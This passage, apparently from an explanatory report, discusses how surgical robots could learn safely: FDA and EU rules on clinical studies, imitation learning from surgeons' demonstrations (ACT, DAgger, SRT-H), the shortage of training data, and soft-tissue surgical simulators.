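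The FDA weighs risk in much the same way. Under Part 812, it may refuse a study if it has reason to believe that the benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge to be gained do not outweigh the risks. A sponsor that honestly forecasts frequent injuries therefore risks refusal. But if it underestimates them, serious injuries beyond the forecast count as unanticipated, and the sponsor must investigate them immediately. If it finds that they pose an unreasonable risk, it must end that part of the study within 15 working days of first learning of them.

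Updating the robot's policy during a study raises a separate difficulty. Sponsors can make some developmental changes to a device without prior approval if they notify the FDA within five working days. The change must not significantly alter the design or basic principles of operation, and sponsors need credible information to support it, such as laboratory or animal tests. It is uncertain whether the FDA would treat each update of a learned policy as a minor change. Even if it did, the sponsor would need evidence for every new version, but a robot that explores on patients would get that evidence by operating on the next patient.

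The FDA allows devices at an early stage to be tested in early feasibility studies, which typically have few subjects, examine initial safety and function, and may lead to changes in the device, according to its *Early Feasibility Studies (EFS) Program*. The FDA's *Investigational Device Exemptions (IDEs) for Early Feasibility Medical Device Clinical Studies* (2013) reserves these studies for cases in which non-clinical tests are unavailable or cannot provide the information that developers need. Under the full guidance, a study is generally expected to have fewer than ten initial subjects. Ten operations of ten minutes each, at ten decisions a second, would yield 60,000 steps, less than 4% of what the simulated fat-retraction policy needed. An early feasibility study could help engineers find out whether a trained robot works in a person, but it is far too small to train the robot by reinforcement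 learning.

Part 812 also provides for treatment use, which gives seriously ill patients access to an investigational device outside a trial. It applies only if they have no satisfactory alternative and a controlled trial of the device for the same use is under way or complete, so it cannot be used to train an untrained robot. Moving the study abroad would not help much either, because a sponsor who uses foreign data to support a US application must normally show that an independent ethics committee reviewed the study and that the subjects gave informed consent.

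### Approval in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, covers clinical investigations in the EU as well as the sale of devices. According to BSI, the British standards organisation, the regulation defines a clinical investigation as a systematic investigation involving one or more people "undertaken to assess the safety or performance of a device", so even a test on a single patient can qualify.

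According to Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, the sponsor of a study meant to support the sale of a robot needs authorisation from each member state where the study will take place. The study cannot go ahead in a country if an ethics committee has given a negative opinion that is valid for the whole country, and at least one lay person must take part in the ethical review. The expected benefits to the subjects or to public health must justify the foreseeable risks, so reviewers may consider future patients, as they may in the United States. But Article 62 requires that the subjects' rights, safety, dignity and well-being prevail over all other interests, and that the study involve as little foreseeable risk as possible.

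A university that had no plan to sell its robot would come under Article 82, which sets fewer conditions and leaves the rest to national law. The article still requires informed consent and ethics review, and the subjects' safety must come first.

In the EU, if a change during a study is likely to substantially affect the subjects' safety, health or rights, the sponsor must notify the member state and normally wait at least 38 days before making it. Training in the retraction experiment took about 800 rounds. If each round produced one such change, the 38-day waits would add up to about 83 years. A sponsor might instead persuade the authorities to approve a learning procedure in advance, but it would then have to show that every policy the procedure might produce is acceptably safe.

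The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a second set of rules. It exempts most research and development done before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In the 2024 text, Article 60 sets up a procedure for such tests that covers systems on a separate list, including software for hiring and credit scoring. Existing rules for testing products such as medical devices remain in force, so a surgical robot must still go through the Medical Device Regulation. In 2025, the European Commission proposed opening the Article 60 procedure to these products as well. The procedure requires that people be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions, which would suit surgery badly because a surgeon cannot simply undo a cut through a bile duct.

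The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Experiments on patients are still regulated during the delay under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021.

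### What the law bans outright

Part 812 and the Medical Device Regulation prohibit running a study without the required review and consent, but neither bans reinforcement learning on patients as a method. None of the practices that the AI Act prohibits concerns surgery. Under Part 812, a researcher may not ask a patient for written consent to a significant-risk study until the FDA and the review board have approved it. The sponsor may not promote the robot during the study or claim that it is safe or effective for the purpose under investigation.

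With approval, the same operation would be legal. But reviewers could hardly find the risks of an unskilled robot necessary or reasonable. This is an inference from the criteria, since no known public decision deals with such a robot. The lack of a public decision proves little, because the FDA generally keeps the existence of an exemption confidential until the device reaches the market or someone makes the study public.

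Reviewers would have more to consider if a robot had already performed well in animals and varied its movements only within a range that surgeons considered equally safe. For trial and error on animals, Part 812 exempts devices that sponsors ship solely for research on laboratory animals, although animal welfare rules still apply.

### Machines that learned on people

Researchers have let machines learn by trial and error on people when a bad attempt did little harm. The example closest to the method described so far is a robotic knee for people who have lost a leg above the knee. A specialist normally adjusts such a knee by hand for each wearer. Wen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Online Reinforcement Learning Control for the Personalization of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, instead used reinforcement learning to set the joint's stiffness, damping and resting angle in each of four phases of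 a step, twelve numbers in all.

Two people, one with an amputation and one without, walked on a treadmill while the algorithm learned. Every few steps, it compared the knee's movement with a target pattern and adjusted the settings. It reached the target after about 300 strides on average, or ten minutes of walking.

A bad setting could make the wearer limp or stumble. Falls can injure people, but a handrail or harness can prevent them, and the researchers can stop the treadmill or restore the earlier settings. The next stride then starts under almost the same conditions as the last, whereas a surgical robot cannot repeat a cut under the same conditions. The algorithm also could not have learned everything it needed without a wearer, because each person walks differently and reacts to the knee's behaviour. The study therefore had a stronger case for needing human subjects than a study of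 an unskilled surgical robot would have.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Exoskeleton Assistance during Walking* (2017), Zhang, Fiers and colleagues tuned a motorised ankle brace on eleven healthy volunteers. Four numbers described how strongly the brace pushed and when. An algorithm tried eight patterns around its current best guess, for two minutes each, and they measured the wearer's breathing to estimate how much energy walking took. The algorithm then moved its guess towards the patterns that took the least energy and tried eight more. After about an hour, the volunteers used 24% less energy on average than when they wore the brace without any push from the motor.

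The machine tried out patterns on people, although this was optimisation rather than reinforcement learning in the strict sense. A poor pattern usually made walking more tiring for two minutes. The volunteers were awake and could ask to stop, which a patient under general anaesthetic cannot do.

The propofol experiment involved a more serious danger, because too high a dose of this anaesthetic can stop a person's breathing. Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia*, let a learned policy control the drug in fifteen healthy volunteers. The policy adjusted the flow of propofol to keep a monitor's index of brain activity near a target.

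In this study, the policy learned by trial and error on simulated patients. The researchers could make the simulation reasonably realistic by using existing mathematical models of how the body absorbs propofol and responds to it. The policy had finished learning before it was used on volunteers, so the study tested it on people without training it on them. Propofol wears off within minutes once the flow stops, and an anaesthetist can support a person's breathing in the meantime.

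## The case for learning from surgeons' demonstrations

Trial and error on patients fails ethical review mainly because it exposes them to injuries that a surgeon would not have caused. Recording a surgeon adds almost no such risk, because the patient has the same operation while a computer saves the images and the surgeon's movements. A policy trained on those recordings starts from a competent surgeon's movements, so it does not need to explore.

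Ji Woong Kim, Axel Krieger, Chelsea Finn and their colleagues, mostly at Johns Hopkins and Stanford, have built their surgical robots on this idea. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that neither hand-written logic nor conventional end-to-end learning copes well with long procedures and the variability of human tissue. On the project page, the group adds that every learned robot makes mistakes, so engineers should build robots that recover from small, non-critical errors instead of trying to eliminate every one. The group also wants robots that surgeons can correct in ordinary speech and that learn from those corrections.

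### Fitting a policy to recordings

For training, a demonstration is a long list of pairs. Each pair contains the camera images at one moment, o, and the movement that the demonstrator made next, a. The policy is a neural network π with millions of adjustable settings, θ. Training adjusts them to make the average error as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ |aᵢ − π_θ(oᵢ)|

N is the number of pairs, and the bars stand for the distance between the recorded movement and the predicted one.

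L is an offline error, which compares predicted movements with recorded ones without letting the policy act. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained 28 policies and cautioned that a lower training error does not necessarily lead to more successful attempts, because a policy can fit its recordings too closely and then fail in a new scene.

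### Action chunks and diffusion

The simplest policy predicts one movement, carries it out and takes a new image. This often makes the instrument jitter, according to *Learning Surgical Robotic Manipulation with 3D Spatial Priors* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Many surgical policies therefore use Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), which predicts a sequence of movements at once. (A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models.) In *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for example, the ACT policies learned to predict 60 movements, or two seconds of motion. On the robot, they carried out 20 movements before predicting again.

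Chunks also reduce the number of decisions the robot makes. At 30 movements a second, a minute of surgery contains 1,800 movements but only 90 chunks of 20. However, the robot does not react to new images during each two-thirds-of-a-second chunk, which could matter if tissue slips or a vessel starts to bleed.

Another difficulty is that good surgeons perform the same task in different ways. Suppose half of the recordings show an instrument passing to the left of a blood vessel and half to the right. A policy that minimises its average error may steer between the two, into the vessel. During training, ACT uses a second network to compress each recorded chunk into a few numbers that describe how the demonstrator moved. After training, it fixes those numbers at their average value so the policy keeps to one style.

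A diffusion policy deals with the problem more directly. In training, the computer adds random noise to recorded movements, and the network learns to remove it using the camera images as a guide. In use, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over several passes until a plausible movement remains. Depending on the starting noise, the movement may pass left or right of the vessel, but it should seldom pass through the middle because no recording did. The repeated passes take time, and the diffusion policy was the slowest of four in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

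### How small errors compound

A copied policy is most reliable in situations that the demonstrators also faced. Suppose it moves a clip applier two millimetres too low. If the demonstrators never did this, the recordings contain no example of what to do next, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong too, and the instrument drifts further from the situations in the data.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

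J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

J(π) is the expected total cost of the policy's actions, and J(π*) is the expected total cost of the expert's. Each decision has a cost of at most 1. T is the number of decisions in the task. ε is the probability that the policy chooses differently from the expert in situations from the expert's demonstrations.

Over T decisions, the probability of making a first mistake is at most Tε. That mistake may put the policy in an unfamiliar situation, where all the remaining decisions, at most T of them, could be wrong too. Multiplying Tε by T gives the square in the bound. With 100 decisions and an error rate of one in 1,000, the bound allows ten bad decisions on average. With 200 decisions, it allows 40. If mistakes did not affect later decisions, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

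This is a worst case, although Ross and colleagues point out that some tasks do reach it. The harm a mistake does depends on whether anyone can undo it. A second result in the same paper replaces T²ε with uTε, where ε is now measured in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. It is small for a missed grasp, because the surgeon can grasp again, but large for a cut through the common bile duct, because taking over no longer helps much.

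Long procedures are difficult even without drift. SRT-H divides the clipping and cutting of a gallbladder's duct and artery into 17 tasks. If each task independently succeeds 99% of the time, the whole sequence succeeds only 84% of the time. At 95% per task, it succeeds 42% of the time. The group emphasizes recovery because it reduces these compounding failures. If the robot notices and repairs nine out of ten of its failures, a 99% success rate per task becomes 99.9%, and the whole sequence succeeds 98% of the time.

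### Recording corrections, and who carries the risk

A robot can learn to recover only if its data include situations that need recovery. Ross and colleagues proposed a way to collect them called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the computer trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy performs the task, mistakes included.
3. For each situation that came up, the expert supplies the action that would have been right.
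4. The computer adds these answers to the data and trains a new policy on all of it. Then the process repeats from step 2.

Under the conditions of the proof, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies is expected to make a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to T rather than T squared. Mistakes in the first tests were harmless because the learners were driving a car in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros.

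In an operation, step 2 would put the patient at risk. Nobody can calculate in advance which situations an imperfect policy will get into, so the policy has to act. In the plain version of DAgger, the expert only labels those situations while the policy keeps control, and nobody steps in to correct its mistakes. Another version lets the expert control some of the movements, which Ross and colleagues recommend for early rounds because the first policies may make many more mistakes than later ones. Even then, the method needs data about the policy's own errors. The policy would start out far more competent than in reinforcement learning, but it would still have to operate on somebody before anyone considered it good enough.

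The Johns Hopkins group collected its corrections on organs from dead pigs. Most were collected without running the policy. A person deliberately put the robot into a bad position, for instance with the grippers misaligned or after a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. Staging mistakes inside a patient would also be unacceptable, since the person at the controls would be making them on purpose. On dead tissue it is safe and quick, but it covers only the mistakes that people think of staging, while DAgger also reveals ones that nobody expected.

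### Surgical Robot Transformer and relative movements

The group's first system of this kind was Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT), from 2024. According to *A Survey on Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Tasks in Robotics* (2025), SRT combined ACT with the da Vinci Research Kit and learned to manipulate tissue, handle a needle and tie knots.

SRT had to work on a robot whose own measurements are imprecise. Each da Vinci arm hangs from set-up joints, which staff adjust before the operation. Sheng and colleagues explain that the robot measures the angles of these joints only with potentiometers, simple electrical sensors that give imprecise readings. The computed position of an instrument can therefore be wrong. A policy that learned to send the instrument to particular coordinates would miss whenever the set-up joints had moved since the recordings.

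SRT's policy instead outputs relative movements, such as two millimetres to the left. Suppose that the measurements are off by a constant amount c. The recorded movement between two points p₁ and p₂ is then

(p₂ + c) − (p₁ + c) = p₂ − p₁

and the error disappears. If the measurements are also rotated, the error does not cancel completely, but a rotation of five degrees shifts the end of a two-millimetre movement by less than 0.2 millimetres. The policy then corrects its course from the next images, much as a person can thread a needle without knowing its coordinates.

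### SRT-H and the pig gallbladders

SRT-H, which appeared in *Science Robotics* in July 2025, extended this method from single tasks to a phase of an operation. The H stands for hierarchical, because one network decides what to do and another moves the arms.

For the recordings in *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a person dissected Calot's triangle before each session until the cystic duct and the artery were clearly visible. A third robot arm held the gallbladder almost upright. The first of the 17 tasks was to grasp the neck of the gallbladder. The demonstrator then put three clips on the left tube, usually the duct, and cut it, returning the instrument to a fixed position after every clip and after the cut. The demonstrator then did the same with the right tube, usually the artery.

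To get many demonstrations from each organ, the team used clips that did not lock and stopped the scissors before they closed. Only the last repetition of each task used a working clip or made a real cut. The published dataset contains about 20 hours of demonstrations from 34 organs, with 13,188 normal demonstrations and 5,155 recoveries. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, SRT-H was trained on around 17 hours of data.

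Two research assistants without clinical jobs, rather than surgeons, recorded the demonstrations after a surgical resident had trained them, and one of the two supplied about 94% of the recordings. Using non-surgeons weakens the claim that the robot acquired surgical expertise from its demonstrators, but it makes the method cheaper because a hospital does not have to release its surgeons for weeks of repetitive recording.

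Here is how the finished system works, as DeepLearning.AI's summary and the project page describe it:

1. Every three seconds, the planner takes the five most recent endoscope images and produces an instruction in words, such as to place the second clip on the left tube.
2. It also decides whether something has gone wrong. If so, it chooses one of 18 kinds of correction, for example to move the right arm further right.
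3. A flag determines which of the two instructions goes to the second network. That network also receives images from the endoscope and from a small camera on each instrument, and it generates about two seconds of motion.
4. The arms carry out part of that motion, and the second network predicts again. When the robot needs a new clip or a different tool, it pauses for a person to change it.

The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time and was right 95% of the time about whether a correction was needed, but it chose the right correction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction need not be serious, because the planner can issue another one three seconds later, as long as the robot has not done anything irreversible by then.

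On eight gallbladders that were not in the training data, SRT-H completed all 17 tasks every time without human correction. The group's videos show the robot correcting its own mistakes. In one, the clip applier closes in on both tubes at once, and the planner redirects it to a single tube. In others, the robot overshoots its target or misses the gallbladder and tries again. It also kept working when the researchers added red dye to imitate blood, which was not in the training data. Eight successes are too few to establish a low failure rate, but they are impressive for a sequence of 17 tasks in which each depends on the earlier ones.

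The group then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. One version had no corrective instructions, another had no cameras on the instruments, and a third skipped the DAgger stage, in which the planner learned from corrections given in words. A fourth replaced the two-part design with a single network. The researchers compared the versions on success, duration and recovery from bad positions, and concluded that the hierarchical design makes the policy better at recovering.

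They also compared SRT-H with an expert surgeon on the same organs, with both making the movements of the operation but not clipping or cutting anything. The robot moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly, but it took nearly 41% longer. A slower operation is less serious than a misplaced clip, but it keeps the patient under anaesthetic for longer. The comparison was preliminary and involved no real clips or cuts, so it shows how the two moved but not how well they operated.

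The experiment does not fully support Krieger's claim, quoted in the newsletter Periop Leader (2025), that the work moves the field towards "robots that truly understand surgical procedures". People had already exposed the duct and the artery, and the robot's instructions referred to them as the left and the right tube. SRT-H therefore did not have to identify the duct, which is the step where the feared injury originates. Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of the organs because of unusual anatomy, such as a duct and an artery that crossed, although those organs would have tested understanding better than the others.

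In its papers, the group is more cautious about the gaps. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from one type of robot and one phase of the operation, and might be less useful for other robots. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by a much larger team that includes Kim and Krieger, describes current surgical models, including SRT-H, as fragile, failing when a procedure varies and struggling to generalise from one task to another. DeepLearning.AI points out that surgeons must also manage bleeding, breathing and instruments that block the view.

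The cameras on the instruments are also a practical obstacle. In the laboratory, the arms reached the gallbladder through an open frame, but Sheng and colleagues note that an instrument with a camera attached would not fit through a trocar. They instead extract depth from the two slightly different images of an ordinary stereo endoscope. They trained a network to do this on recordings of real surgery and 30,000 artificial image pairs they had generated with known depths. Their policy tied knots and dissected animal organs without the extra cameras.

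### The shortage of recordings

Before 2026, the largest public dataset of its kind from a single surgical robot was ImitateCholec, which has twenty hours of data, very little for modern machine learning. JIGSAWS, a dataset of practice tasks that many groups have used for a decade, has about three hours. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) explain that data is scarce partly because nobody may repeat an operation on a patient just to collect more, and because operating theatres and expert surgeons are expensive. Nelson and colleagues add privacy rules, ethics review and the difficulty of getting movement data out of commercial robots.

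Open-H-Embodiment was an attempt to solve the problem by pooling data from more than 50 institutions, including several robot makers. They contributed 119 datasets with 780 hours of video and matching movement data from 20 kinds of robot. Gallbladder removals account for 172 hours and prostate operations for 169. The material ranges from computer simulations to live clinical procedures, and some of it shows ultrasound examinations, so not all 780 hours are useful for teaching a robot to operate.

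Nelson and colleagues used the data to adapt a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes images and an instruction in words and returns movements. Such models first learn from huge collections of general images, text and robot recordings. Without surgical data, they had done badly in SutureBot, an earlier suturing benchmark, where an ACT policy trained only on a few hours of suturing beat three of them by a wide margin. In the new tests, only the adapted model, GR00T-H, completed a suturing task from beginning to end, succeeding in 25% of attempts. On a 29-step suturing sequence ex vivo, its average success was 64%.

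These results are good evidence that surgical data help, but not that 780 hours is enough. A model that fails to finish three out of four attempts would be no use to a surgeon, and an average of 64% over 29 steps does not mean that the robot completed 64% of the sequences. The team also trained a world model on the recordings for use in simulation. This network predicts what the camera will show after a movement.

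### Learning from videos without movement data

Hospitals and universities already have large collections of surgical videos. These show a wide variety of real tissue, but most lack the record of movements that imitation learning needs. Chen and colleagues, from the same Johns Hopkins group, tried to reconstruct that record.

Their program draws a three-dimensional model of the instrument over each video frame, then shifts and turns the model until it matches the real instrument's outline and appearance. A penalty on abrupt changes keeps the estimated path smooth, and a fixed formula corrects the estimated depth. The change in position from one frame to the next becomes the training label.

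The labels are rough, with the estimated position off by an average of 6.3 millimetres for a needle driver and 9.5 millimetres for scissors. An earlier method from the group, *SurgiPose* (2025), was off by 12 millimetres with the needle driver. Errors of this size would be alarming if the robot had to move to the estimated position, but the policy learns relative movements, so the constant part of the error cancels, as it does with the set-up joints. Chen and colleagues also gave the videos half the weight of the exact recordings they had made on phantoms.

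They tested the method on two short tasks using ACT and two vision-language-action models, with 20 attempts per policy in each setting. For picking up a needle, they compared policies trained on 500 phantom demonstrations with policies also trained on 500 video clips. Adding the videos raised the average success rate by 29 percentage points on pig liver and gallbladder and by 14 points on chicken breast with fake blood. The rate fell by about two points on the practice pad, where the phantom demonstrations came from.

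Two further comparisons show that the estimated movements mattered. Policies trained with the same videos but with every label set to zero improved by only 2.5 points on animal tissue, while the matching policies with estimated labels improved by 16.7 points. Doubling the number of phantom demonstrations made the policies slightly better on the practice pad but worse everywhere else.

In the other task, the robot had to cut a clipped duct or artery. Adding videos raised success by 42 points on normal pig gallbladders and by 23 points on organs where the duct and the artery had swapped places or were not fully dissected. Policies trained with the videos targeted the wrong tube less often than policies trained only on the phantom.

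The gallbladder result is limited evidence about learning from hospital videos, because the clips came from ImitateCholec and show the same laboratory set-up on dead pig organs, with the movement data withheld. The needle clips are a better test because they came from other public collections of da Vinci recordings, one of them made during prostate operations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that success on real tissue was still far from reliable, and neither task was long enough for errors to build up as they could over a whole procedure.

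### How far a few demonstrations go

Researchers can also address the data shortage by choosing a task that needs less data. Wang and colleagues studied one such task in open surgery, where an assistant keeps the thread tight while the surgeon sews. After each stitch, the assistant finds the loose thread, grasps it and pulls it out of the way. A mistake usually only delays the operation, since the surgeon still drives the needle.

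The researchers recorded 160 demonstrations, less than an hour in total, with an inexpensive robot arm and two webcams. They used them to train four policies: ACT, a diffusion policy, and two vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and the much larger π0. Each policy then tried 20 times to grasp a thread that a person held still over a silicone pad. To test robustness, they removed the blue surgical drape around the pad, exposing the table and laboratory clutter.

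| Policy | Success with drape | Success without drape | Average time per attempt with drape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 10% | 13.8 seconds |
| Diffusion policy | 65% | 10% | 27.8 seconds |
| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | 10.9 seconds |
| π0 | 75% | 50% | 6.6 seconds |

With the drape in place, the best policy succeeded only five more times in 20 attempts than the worst, a difference that could be chance. The drops in success without the drape are harder to attribute to chance. In 18 of its 20 attempts without the drape, the diffusion policy no longer made any coherent move towards the thread, although neither the thread nor the pad had changed. The policy was in the kind of unfamiliar situation described by the theory of compounding error, but it was there from the first image rather than because of its own earlier mistakes.

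Most failures under the familiar conditions were depth errors, in which the gripper stopped short of the thread or went past it. More demonstrations did not fix them. Wang and colleagues suspect that two ordinary cameras do not provide enough information about the distance to a thin thread.

π0 then assisted a surgeon who was sewing the pad. The robot handled 23 of 25 stitches correctly, or 92%. The success rate was higher than in the first test partly because the surgeon could nudge the thread a few millimetres towards the gripper, as one might for a human assistant. But the stitches came in five rounds of five, and the robot completed only three of the rounds, or 60%. This is close to the 66% expected if each stitch independently has a 92% chance of success.

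Mazza and colleagues, in Dresden, achieved similar results with 120 demonstrations of a different assistant's job. The surgeon points to a piece of bowel, and the robot grasps it, waits until the surgeon grasps the other end, then pulls it straight and keeps it under tension. The researchers added to ACT a small specialised network for each of the job's five phases and a classifier that identifies the current phase. On a phantom, the standard ACT policy succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts and the extended policy in 17. The extended policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts on ex vivo pig bowel, without training on real tissue.

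In Dresden, however, the vision-language-action models, SmolVLA and π0.5, each failed all 20 of their attempts. SmolVLA made movements that the researchers call erratic and dangerous. π0.5 is a successor to the model that did best at following sutures, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why the results differed. Grasping a thread in front of two webcams resembles the tabletop tasks in general robot data more than working with a surgeon through an endoscope does, and the bowel task has to happen in a strict order. Mazza and colleagues attribute the failures to having too little data for such large models. For now, a model's size and general training do not predict whether it will be good at a surgical task.

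### Whether a copy can exceed its teachers

A robot could be useful without being better than surgeons. Nelson and colleagues cite a projection that the United States will be short 13,000 to 86,000 surgeons by 2036. If a policy could reliably do the routine parts of an operation as well as an average surgeon, it could relieve some of that shortage, and patients whose surgeons are below average would be better off.

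The bounds of Ross and colleagues limit how much worse than its expert a policy can be, but do not guarantee that it will be better. In practice, a policy can outperform the surgeons it learns from in some respects. If ten surgeons each place a clip with a typical random error of two millimetres, the average of their positions will typically be off by only about 0.6 millimetres, so a policy that learns the average is more accurate than any of them usually is. Researchers can also delete clumsy demonstrations, or combine one surgeon's dissection with another's suturing. A policy also does not get tired over a long day.

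SRT-H's smoother movements are weak evidence of this effect. A fair test would compare the robot with the people it had copied, and the surgeon in that comparison was not one of them. Smoothness is also only an indirect measure of what matters to the patient.

Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the surgeons share. If all ten place the clip a millimetre too high, the robot will too. The robot also cannot copy a better technique that none of them has demonstrated.

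Training only on operations after which the patient did well might help with common problems, such as long operating times, but it would make almost no difference to bile duct injuries. If surgeons cause such an injury in three of every 1,000 operations, removing those three recordings leaves the policy with nearly the same training data as before, and with no examples of the mistake it most needs to avoid.

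## The case for practising in simulation

A simulator is a computer model of the robot, its instruments and the tissue. In it, a policy can repeatedly make serious mistakes that surgeons' recordings rarely contain, such as cutting the wrong duct, without hurting anyone. Supporters of simulation say this answers the main objection to trial and error.

Two projects show how freely a robot can fail in simulation. In *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation*, Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to pull back a sheet of tissue. They set the penalty for collisions to zero at first and raised it gradually over ten million steps. The policy soon learned the task, but with many collisions, and became gentler only later. A review board could hardly approve training in that order on patients. In *SimRetract*, Wang, Yang and colleagues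 (2026) used a program to test 216,000 ways of grasping a surgical instrument, about 94% of which failed.

Practice in a simulator might also produce robots that are better than surgeons, because reinforcement learning rewards any movement that leads to a good result, even if no surgeon has ever made it. In the board game Go, for example, the AI company DeepMind built a program called AlphaGo Zero that learned only by playing against itself. In 2017, it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

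But the simulated games of Go followed exactly the same rules as real ones. A surgical simulator only approximates a patient, so a new technique that succeeds in it may be a real improvement, or may work only because of an error in the model. Robots can therefore learn to surpass surgeons in simulation only if the simulator is accurate in situations that surgeons have never recorded, where accuracy is hardest to check.

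### How a simulator models soft tissue

A common way to simulate soft tissue is the finite element method. The computer divides the tissue into many small tetrahedra, pyramids with a triangular base, that share corners with their neighbours. When an instrument pulls on one corner, the surrounding tetrahedra change shape, resist, and pull on the next ones. At each time step, the computer calculates how every corner moves from Newton's second law:

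M a = f_ext + f_contact − f_int(x)

Here x is the list of corner positions, a is their acceleration and M is their mass. The outside forces f_ext include gravity and the pull of the gripper. The contact forces f_contact push objects apart where they touch, and f_int(x) is the tissue's resistance to being deformed. The computer moves the corners a tiny distance and repeats the calculation, often hundreds of times for each simulated second.

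The resistance depends on stiffness, which someone has to supply. For a simple strip of tissue, the force needed to stretch it is

F = E A ΔL / L

where E is the stiffness of the material, A the cross-section of the strip, L its length and ΔL the stretch. Suppose a strip of membrane is 50 millimetres long, has a cross-section of 20 square millimetres and a stiffness of 10 kilopascals. Stretching it by 5 millimetres takes 0.02 newtons, roughly the weight of two paper clips. If inflammation has made the strip five times as stiff, the same movement takes 0.1 newtons. A policy that had learned on the softer strip how far to pull would put five times the intended force on the stiffer one. (These numbers are only an illustration.) Living tissue is also more complicated than this formula, because it stiffens as it stretches, slackens when an instrument holds it for a while, and tears at a point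 that nobody can measure beforehand in a particular patient.

Contact is another source of error. The computer checks at every step whether two objects overlap and, if so, pushes them apart, but a fast-moving instrument can be deep inside an object before the next check. Long, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Human-in-the-loop Embodied Intelligence with Interactive Simulation Environment for Surgical Robot Learning*, ran into this problem when people made sudden movements in their simulator, so they limited the force and speed of the simulated motors. Simulators also replace complicated shapes with simpler ones to save computing time. The retraction simulator of Scheikl and colleagues registered a collision when the gripper entered a box drawn around the tissue in its resting shape, even if the tissue had since moved. It also simplified grasping by attaching the tissue to the gripper automatically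 once the gripper was below the surface and within 3 millimetres of the right point.

Setting all these values is partly guesswork. Long and colleagues started from real measurements of properties such as mass and stiffness, then repeatedly adjusted them by hand until the simulation looked as realistic as possible. That is feasible for plastic pegs and needles, which are the same every time. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that even advanced simulators that can model cutting, stitching and burning do not realistically reproduce tissue made of several materials.

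### What the simulators provide

Research groups have released several surgical simulators as free, open-source software. SurRoL comes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Long and colleagues extended it to let people operate the virtual robot with two hand-held devices and record demonstrations. *ORBIT-Surgical* (Yu, Moghani and colleagues, 2024) builds on simulation software from the chip maker NVIDIA.

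| Simulator | Practice tasks | Soft tissue | Physics runs on a graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SurRoL | Ten at first, such as picking up a needle and moving pegs, with five more in 2023 | Not at first, added later | No |
| LapGym | Twelve, from threading a rope to dissecting tissue | Yes | No |
| Surgical Gym | Five, such as reaching a target and following a path | No | Yes |
| ORBIT-Surgical | Fourteen, such as handing over a needle and inserting a tube into an artificial vessel | Yes | Yes |

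The last column matters because graphics processors can run thousands of copies of a scene at once. In Surgical Gym, Schmidgall and colleagues ran 20,000 copies on a single, fairly modest graphics processor. Surgical Gym stores the positions of all the robots in one large table and updates every row together. The policy reads the whole table and returns 20,000 actions. The graphics processor also calculates the rewards, so no time is lost sending data to and from the computer's main processor.

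A million steps of reaching for a target took 2.9 seconds this way, or 6.8 seconds including policy updates. An earlier retraction policy needed 1.6 million steps, which would take about 44 hours on a real robot but 11 seconds at the slower of these two speeds.

That comparison makes the simulator look better than it is, because reaching for a target involves no tissue. Yu and colleagues measured 189,732 steps a second for reaching in ORBIT-Surgical but only 2,048 for handling a soft object, which was still 27 times as fast as LapGym's 77. At those speeds, the ten million steps of the retraction training would take about 80 minutes in ORBIT-Surgical and 36 hours in LapGym, not counting time for learning or producing camera images. In 2024, ORBIT-Surgical could not yet produce images for thousands of copies at once, so its fast training relied on exact positions that a real robot would have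 to estimate.

Published speeds also depend heavily on who measured them. Yu and colleagues recorded 129 steps a second for SurRoL on a reaching task, while Schmidgall and colleagues recorded 4,124, and both groups were comparing it with their own product. Their computers and settings differed, but the 32-fold gap is a good reason to be cautious about claims of a 100-fold or 1,000-fold speed advantage.

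Adding more copies helps only up to a point. Each copy has to run for at least about 25 steps, or half a second of simulated time, between updates, because the algorithm cannot estimate how good an action was with too little data on what followed.

A fast simulator is not enough to make a hard task learnable. In ORBIT-Surgical, a policy trained on 1,000 demonstrations of handing a needle from one gripper to the other failed in every test. When Yu and colleagues split the task into three parts and trained a policy for each, the simulated robot succeeded in four of ten attempts.

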